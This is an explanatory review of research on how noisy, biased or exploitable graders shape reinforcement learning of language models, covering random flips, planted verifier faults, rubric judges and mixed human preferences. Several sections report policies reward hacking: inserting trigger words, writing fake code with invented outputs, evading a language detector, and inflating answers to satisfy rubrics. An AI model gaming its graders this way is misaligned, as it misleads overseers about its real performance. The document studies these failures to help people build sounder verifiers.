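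When every result in a group flips, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 0.9A − 0.1A = 0.8A, which is J times the correct advantage A. A group of eight right responses then looks like eight wrong ones, but the rewards are still equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If each verdict instead has a separate 10% chance of flipping, 57% of such groups contain at least one reversed verdict. When only one or two verdicts in the group are reversed, each gets an advantage of at least 1.7 in size. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so publishing only that rate leaves out whether verdicts flip together or separately, which is important.

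Qwen3 8B tolerated quite high rates of whole-group flips. Its average reward late in training stayed within 1 point of its level under correct grading at rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These are estimates from a few runs, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the model was clearly less reliable at writing correct programs. Its best share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, although it solved as many as before when it had 16 attempts.

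El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped the verdicts on individual responses and used the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the final accuracy of two small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
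| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Llama-3.2-1B lost 30.7 points in the last row, the largest loss in the experiments. The smallest loss was 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on harder competition problems at J = 0.3. Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points on the same problems at the same J. Llama-3.2-3B lost more at J = 0.7, where there was less noise, than at J = 0.3. More noise should not help, so chance differences between runs probably account for a point or two.

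### Why the results disagree

The measured effect of random grading error depends heavily on how long training runs, because stopping before the noisy runs catch up can make a delay look like a permanent loss. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 8B with correct grading reached its best score after about 209 steps on average, and the comparison ran to step 259, so a somewhat slower run had time to reach its best score too. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, even the run with perfect grading was still improving at the end, so any slowdown showed up as a lower score. El Mansouri and colleagues also trained for a fixed number of passes through the data.

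When training penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, random grading error can permanently reduce the improvement from training. Training settles where the penalty and the reward balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point closer to the starting model, however long training continues. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues each proved a version of this.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the weight of the penalty. Suppose a policy starts out right 20% of the time and the verifier has a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for GRPO predicts a final accuracy of 84%, compared with practically 100% for a perfect verifier. With a weight of 0.04, it predicts more than 99.9% for both verifiers. The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy under the penalty, which real training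 does not, so the exact figures mean little. But they show that proving noise lowers the final accuracy doesn't establish that the drop is large enough to notice.

Part of the gap may also come from clipping, the limit on how far one batch can shift a response's probability. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy after training with noisy grades by about 6 points. Rad and colleagues calculated that clipping hardly affects the average direction of learning when updates are small. These results can both be true, because clipping also limits how far a single misgraded response can move the policy, which matters most when updates are large.

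The choice of model makes a large difference that nobody has explained well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed where Qwen2.5-7B barely suffered, but Llama-3.2-3B lost almost no accuracy in the experiment where Qwen3-4B lost more than half, so model family alone doesn't explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi also mention an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which random errors only delayed learning, except that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, finished lower when the verifier rejected half of its right responses. J doesn't account for what makes one model more tolerant than another, so developers can't use J alone to predict how much noise their own model will withstand.

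### When coin tosses raised the score

Random rewards have raised a model's accuracy on one benchmark, although training should not help when J is zero, because the reward then contains no information about which responses are right. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, add that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

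Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit lets a probability rise by at most 20% of its current value, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training on random grades may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to work through maths problems in the style of computer code, which works well for it, so doing this more often would raise its score.

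Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They found that clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but greater predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Wu and colleagues, who gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push Qwen2.5 models away from general reasoning and towards retrieving stored answers. This would also explain why the gains mostly disappeared on newer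 problems.

Chen and colleagues object that Llama and QwQ models also gained from random rewards. QwQ is another Alibaba model, so the Llama result is stronger evidence, though it conflicts with Shao and colleagues' results for that family. Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model. A random reward does harm when a wrong response scores higher than a right one. A strong model writes few wrong responses, so this happens less often, and training is more likely to help than to hurt.

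Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this last explanation directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, saved shortly before and shortly after its developers began adding higher-quality, task-focused text to its training data. Each version answered newly generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both versions on the same answers with the same rewards, 16 times for each combination.

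| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers. Both versions saw the same wrong answers with the same undeserved rewards, so the number of undeserved rewards can't explain why the later version gained more. It may still explain why the later version's answers were better training material. Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation either, because the problems were new.

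The prompt also matters. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that random updates can strengthen abilities that the model has but doesn't use reliably, if the prompt elicits them. They identify two of the factors but don't explain how they combine, and they concede that the model may only be learning a steadier way to produce answers.

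Gains from random rewards are unreliable. One later version of OLMo-2 gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of that gain came from four runs that reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the same stage of development, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising even the version from just before this stage by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

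Mao and colleagues proved that coin tosses contain no hidden information about the answers. If the rewards are independent of the responses, replacing the answer key with any other key would leave the whole course of training unchanged. The proof covers average results but not the best run, because a developer who tests 16 runs and picks the best has used the answer key to choose it.

Random rewards can change a model's accuracy because accuracy depends partly on habits, such as the style of reasoning or the format of the answer, and random updates can shift these habits. Rad and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately, so a habit strengthened on one prompt doesn't affect the answers to another.

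A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, so a developer who saw a 22-point gain from a new verifier would not know whether its verdicts had contributed anything. The developer could check by repeating the training with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi recommend this, along with testing more than one model family and using benchmarks newer than the model. These checks are widely needed because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

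Two of the experiments with flipped verdicts included a test with uninformative rewards. Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points when J was zero, and Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B's large gain with 40% of the rewards reversed must therefore have come mostly from the little correct information that remained.

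## When is a consistent error worse than a noisy one?

A consistent grading error does more harm than a noisy one when it rewards something the policy can learn to do more often. Random errors mostly cancel out over many updates, but an error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature, such as a particular word, keeps pushing updates in the same direction.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a sum and gets two right, but the verifier also accepts one of the six wrong attempts. The three accepted attempts each get an advantage of +1.29, and the five rejected ones each get −0.77. If the verifier's errors are random, the next wrong attempt it rewards will probably have little in common with this one. But if it accepts anything that contains the word "Certainly", every undeserved reward reinforces the use of that word.

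The error rate then rises during training, although the verifier hasn't changed. If 5% of wrong responses contain the word when training starts, and the verifier has no other fault, its false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95. If the policy learns to use the word every time, the false positive rate reaches 100% and J falls to 0. Every response then gets the same reward, so the policy stops learning. A repeatability test would not detect this fault at either stage, because the verifier always gives the same response the same verdict.

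### Faults built into a verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by adding known faults to a perfect verifier. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers could track both the reward the faulty verifier gave and the reward a correct one would have given. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with correct grading.

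The runs had four kinds of outcome. In ideal training, the verifier makes practically no errors and accuracy rises normally. In a delay, accuracy lags behind ideal training but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, usually to a very low level. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new problems, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

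| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
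| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

"Delay" understates OLMo's loss, since its score of 80.0% is 13.5 points below its result with correct grading. Still, every plateau is below 80.0%, and the collapsed models scored far below their levels before training, which were 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

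When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the reward, which left the models little to learn from and caused the plateaus. The plateaued models could still do the sums. The Qwen model trained with "Certainly" was less reliable on any single attempt, but given 16 attempts at each problem it solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with correct grading.

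The pattern held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, tried two other training algorithms, and trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for 250 steps.

### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

The verifier treated the two words identically, but they led to different behaviour. The models trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Those trained with "python" wrote what looked like code and then made up its output, because they couldn't run it. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

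Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call the conditional advantage:

C = average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger

A response's true advantage is the advantage it would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose 20% of the responses to a problem are right. Each right response then has a true advantage of +2, and each wrong one −0.5. If 30% of the responses containing the trigger are right, their average true advantage, C, is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25, which means they are better than the average response. If only 15% of them are right, C is about −0.13, which means they are worse.

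The other quantity that matters is how often the model produces the trigger before training. To test both, the researchers picked about 60 three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses, and trained a separate copy of the model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
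|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Training with phrases that correlated with better answers led to plateaus, whether the phrases were common or rare. Phrases that correlated with worse answers ruined training when they were common but did almost no harm when they were rare. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt and never giving an answer.

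The researchers say that rare phrases of this kind die out because correct grading would not reinforce them. This explanation is incomplete because the faulty verifier rewards the phrase whenever it appears. More plausibly, the verifier reinforces both right answers and the phrase early in training, and if right answers are much more common, they become dominant before the phrase spreads. Once every response in a group is right, adding the phrase brings no further advantage.

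In a further experiment, making the verifier's error less repeatable made it less harmful. The researchers changed the "python" fault so that the verifier accepted a wrong response with the word only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault, and training was close to normal.

This may be because GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. If the fault makes the verifier accept wrong "python" responses half the time, they earn 0.5 on average, which beats the group's average only while the verifier accepts fewer than half of all responses. Once right answers push the group's average above 0.5, training begins to suppress the word. If the fault occurs every time, these responses earn 1 and can never fall below the average.

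### Why the starting error rate misleads

A verifier that accepted wrong answers only when they contained "python" lowered Qwen's score by 85 points. One that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered it by only 3.4 points, although that fault sounds much worse.

In a stricter comparison using near misses, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer in some runs and only those below it in others. Although each new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, training went worse than with the original, especially for OLMo. An error range centred on the right answer at least keeps the model's answers near it, whereas a one-sided range probably trains the model to answer too high or too low.

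Models can also learn from a verifier that starts with a very high error rate. In another test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at the sums, though later than usual.

The same fault can affect two models differently, so its effect can't be predicted from the verifier alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault involving that word had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which only held back the other two models, made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. It could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

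### Rule checkers and trained judges

These experiments used planted faults, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar contrast between ordinary graders of mathematical answers. When rule checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they also rejected about 14% of right answers. To recover some of these, the researchers had a small model judge recheck every answer the rules rejected.

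They used the judge in its original form and also fine-tuned a copy for grading. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. The share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. The fine-tuned judge was therefore better on both counts, and a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each grader:

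| Grader used in training | Best average score on six maths benchmarks | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | stable |
| Rules, then original judge | 57.3 | stable |
| Rules, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | collapse |

After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, but evaluation by GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check, showed no matching improvement. By the end, true accuracy had fallen steeply, and the policy had learned to produce responses that the judge consistently overrated.

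The accuracy test missed the weakness because it used ordinary answers. A weakness that affects one ordinary answer in a thousand hardly changes a judge's accuracy, but training can make that answer the policy's usual response. The rule checkers' mistakes were less dangerous because they were wrong rejections, which give the policy nothing to exploit. They still hurt performance, since adding the original judge raised the score by 2.3 points.

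Huang and colleagues later tried to fool the original judge too, and often succeeded. They suspect that it held up during training only because the policy was too weak to find its faults. If so, a stronger policy might find them.

Another judge, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It was much harder to fool, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's with no collapse. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this kind. But this version of xVerify was also twice the size of the fine-tuned judge and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show that leaving out the reasoning caused the better results.

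Chance also affects whether a policy finds a fault in its judge. Gupta and Joshi report that training against another flawed judge collapsed in 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs. A developer who trained against that judge only once would have had an even chance of seeing no collapse.

The length of training also matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that plants known biases in a rubric judge and records when the policy starts to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies started to exploit six of the eight biases after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two, so a trial run of 60 steps would have made all eight look harmless.

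### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply its rubric well and still train a worse model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical experiment in which the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three more capable models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

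On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. The model's answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones.

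Even without the rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Its verdict was therefore not a neutral measure of quality, and its preference for the original model may partly reflect those instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting, and they describe the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline in quality as a correlation.

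A separate benchmark, HealthBench, did not reveal the problem. The trained model's score on it rose for most of training and then held steady. Doctors wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but these also give 76% of their weight to things an answer should contain, so the benchmark has much of the same blind spot.

When the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the medical answers, overall quality fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for the strong judge. Qin and colleagues also found that all eleven models they tested sometimes wrote rubrics that let an unsupported answer score at least as well as an honest one. Rubrics based on a list of what an honest answer may claim never did so in their hardest tests.

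Judges can also give credit for content that isn't there. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met. To measure how common this error is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. These figures assume the deletions were complete.

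One such mistake can reverse a training update. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.5, so training should make the 0.4 response less likely. If the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to that response's score, it rises to 0.6 and the average rises to 0.55, so training makes the response more likely instead. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges, the training reward rose while the scores from a stricter panel fell.

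### Consistent errors that did little harm

Some errors recur every time, yet the policy learns almost nothing from them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 short programming problems from MBPP. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per problem, which many wrong programs passed. The other half used about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang kept everything else the same and had chosen the main comparison in advance.

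After 400 steps, the runs with the original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward than those with the extra tests. On problems outside the training set, though, the resulting Qwen model was only 0.20 points less accurate, with an upper limit of 0.75 points. Both early and late in training, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, so the policy had not learned to write more of them. Zhang's audit found that only about half of these programs were wrong.

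These false positives were as repeatable as the "python" fault, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. But each weak test let through different mistakes, so no single habit earned undeserved rewards across many problems. The untrained models were already making most of the same mistakes. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones over the right ones. All the reward went to wrong code only when every accepted program in a group was wrong. Even if every program that failed the extra tests is counted as wrong, this happened in only 12% to 14% of the groups that had any accepted program.

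Zhang's result does not rule out some harm. Training improved the Qwen model by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. The three models tested had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find loopholes that these could not. Zhang ran two of them for 800 steps and saw no growth in rewards for programs that failed the extra tests, but would probably have missed a rise of four points in one of the two.

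Consistent rejections are often harmless too, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected right answers that used a common formatting marker, both Qwen and OLMo dropped the marker and finished within half a point of their normal accuracy. The reverse rule, which rejected right answers without the marker, made little difference to Qwen but left OLMo 8.9 points lower.

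A policy can learn to avoid a verifier's fault only if the fault depends on something the policy can change. If a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject. Real rule checkers may make some mistakes of this kind, because some problems have answers that people can write in many ways. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a model trained with an ordinary rule checker finished at 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected the wrong rejections.

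### Does structure matter more than rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error, by which they mainly mean whether the policy can find and reproduce it, matters more than its rate. The arithmetic experiments strongly support this, because the verifier with fewer errors at the start sometimes produced the worse model. Huang and colleagues' finding that a more accurate judge trained a worse policy is also consistent with this.

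The conclusion that exploitable errors do more damage may be circular, because Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Developers can avoid this circularity by measuring the conditional advantage and the starting frequency before training. But to measure the conditional advantage, they need to know which answers are actually correct and which trigger to look for, and they often know neither.

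When errors have the same structure, the error rate still matters. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. The average score on five maths benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were. In another study in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The stronger of Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges also did less damage.

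A starting error rate can also be informative when the policy can't learn the error. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each problem and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These counts ranked the problems in nearly the same order as the share of rewards that later went to such programs, with a correlation of 0.80. The starting rate becomes unreliable when training changes how often the policy triggers the error, so developers need to measure it again as training proceeds. Even a later measurement doesn't fully determine model quality, since the symmetric and one-sided tolerances for near misses both ended with false positive rates close to 100%, but the one-sided ones produced worse models.

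All of this rests on a narrow set of experiments. The only study that compared many kinds of error under controlled conditions used a single type of arithmetic problem, and it tested the two predictive quantities on one model. Across the survey, most tasks were mathematical, nearly all training studies used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders used for AI agents, but no study that trained an agent against a faulty grader.

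## What does a model learn from graders who apply different standards?

Training data can contain contradictory verdicts even when every grader applies their own standard consistently and correctly. Each of the ten doctors who split six to four over a short medical reply would give the same verdict again. But if the dataset doesn't record who gave each verdict, or why, the ten doctors look like one grader who keeps changing their mind.

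*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a verdict but isn't given to the reward model. The grader's identity is hidden context if the developer pools verdicts anonymously. The objective can be too, if one team labels for helpfulness and another for safety. Even the day of the week counts if it changes what people choose.

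Their definition of hidden influence also covers ordinary random error. They prove that if the influence adds a random amount to each response's value, drawn independently from the same distribution for every response, preference learning still ranks responses by their average value (under a mild condition on the distribution). This result doesn't apply to graders with different standards, because a doctor who wants every side effect listed raises the value of some responses and not others.

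### A reward model counts votes

Developers usually train a reward model by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when the choices come from different standards, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Here it means a response's average chance of winning a comparison:

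Borda count of a = average, over all responses b, of P(a chosen over b)

The theorem holds because, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its recorded win rate. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as the recorded win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

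A win rate contains no information about how much anyone cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer an answer without the grant by 1 point, and 20% prefer an answer with it by 10 points:

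| | Value to 80% of raters | Value to 20% of raters | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mentions the grant | 0 | 11 | 2.2 | 20% |
| B: leaves it out | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 80% |

A is worth more on average, but the reward model scores B higher by log(80/20), or about 1.39. The margin would be the same if the grant were worth 1,100 points to the poorer students.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average value raters place on each response from comparisons alone, because even unlimited comparisons don't always contain enough information. Numerical ratings do contain enough if one point means the same to every rater, since a model fitted to them by least squares converges on the average. But averaging gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme ratings, which the researchers warn could be quite dangerous.

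Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model ranks red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes gives red a score about 0.3 higher than blue, which predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% do.

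Green causes this result even though nobody ranks it first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. A developer can therefore change which of two responses a reward model scores higher by changing the other responses in the dataset. For this reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda count relative to the distribution of responses that graders saw.

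Graders can change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red's total falls to 4, green's rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives graders an incentive to misreport, but they did not test whether any do.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates the ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value of what training selects, for the least favourable population. The ratio depends on β, which describes how reliably people choose the option they value more. When β is large, the ratio can reach at least about β for Borda count, while for Nash learning from human feedback it is at most about β/2. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a head-to-head vote, so in the colour example it would choose blue. These are worst cases, and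 an ordinary group of raters may lose much less.

Pass-or-fail verdicts on single responses lead to a slightly different compromise. If a randomly chosen one of the ten doctors grades each response, the short reply that six of them pass earns an average reward of 0.6. If the policy also writes a version that mentions the rare side effect the other four want included, and all ten doctors pass it, that version earns 1 and GRPO makes it more probable. Mixed standards do little harm when one response can satisfy them all. But if the six doctors would fail any reply that mentions the side effect, no reply can average more than 0.6, and training favours what the six want.

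### Helpful and harmless in one dataset

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines two standards. People chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of its comparisons and the more harmless reply in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves together, with no indication of which standard had produced each label.

They tested the three models on jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe reply and a harmful one. They also checked how often each model agreed with people about which of two replies to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

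| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the first model's judgement of helpfulness but lost much of the second model's caution. A harmful reply usually does what the user asked, so it wins on helpfulness, and in a quarter of cases its helpfulness outweighed the harm. That rate came from the mix of labels and the other replies in the dataset, not from a decision by the developer. The experiment covers only the reward models' scores, because the researchers did not train a chatbot with those models.

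Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of values for each response instead of one score. In the simpler version, each response gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a beats b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a leads by 1 point and both standard deviations are 0.5, a should win 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it should win only 64%. Training can therefore account for a divisive response by widening its range. A second version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. In both, the width is meant to reflect hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink as the dataset grows.

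Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked the replies by the first percentile of their predicted values, a pessimistic estimate that penalises wide ranges. One test prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful reply had the higher mean, but its range was so wide that the safe reply had the higher first percentile.

| Method, trained on both halves | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
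|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range did not help by itself, because both versions did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked replies by the mean. The improvement came from the pessimistic ranking, which is another choice of standard. It suits jailbreaks because the risky reply is also the one graders disagree about. In the grant example, the answer that mentions the grant has the wider range, and its first percentile is 0, compared with 1 for the answer that leaves it out. A developer who used the pessimistic ranking would therefore favor the answer that omits the grant, and poorer students would again go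 without the information.

The same method can help a developer detect that a dataset mixes standards. It measures r², the share of the variation in predicted values that comes from differences between responses and not from hidden context. In both versions of the method, r² was lower on the combined data than on either half. For the simpler version, it was 0.89 on the helpful half, 0.77 on the harmless half and 0.53 on both together. For the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 is the result for mixed data in one version and for a single objective in the other, no fixed threshold will separate single-objective datasets from mixed ones.

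### Principles that leave the choice to the grader

Developers can try to prevent such conflicts by writing down the principles that graders should follow. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a list would settle. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that gathered rules for chatbots from the public. They applied these to two datasets of human choices, PKU-SafeRLHF, which is a safety dataset from Peking University, and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. For each pair of replies, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or whether the principle favoured neither.

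Buyl and colleagues sorted the pairs into three groups. In the first, the principles conflict because at least two of them favour different replies. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. In the second, no principle favours either reply. In the third, the principles agree, meaning that at least one favours a reply and none opposes it.

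The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed on a reply or favored neither. Where they agreed, the human annotators chose the other reply 28.9% of the time on HH-RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14.4% when annotators chose the better reply overall, 20.0% when they chose the more helpful one and 14.0% when they chose the safer one.

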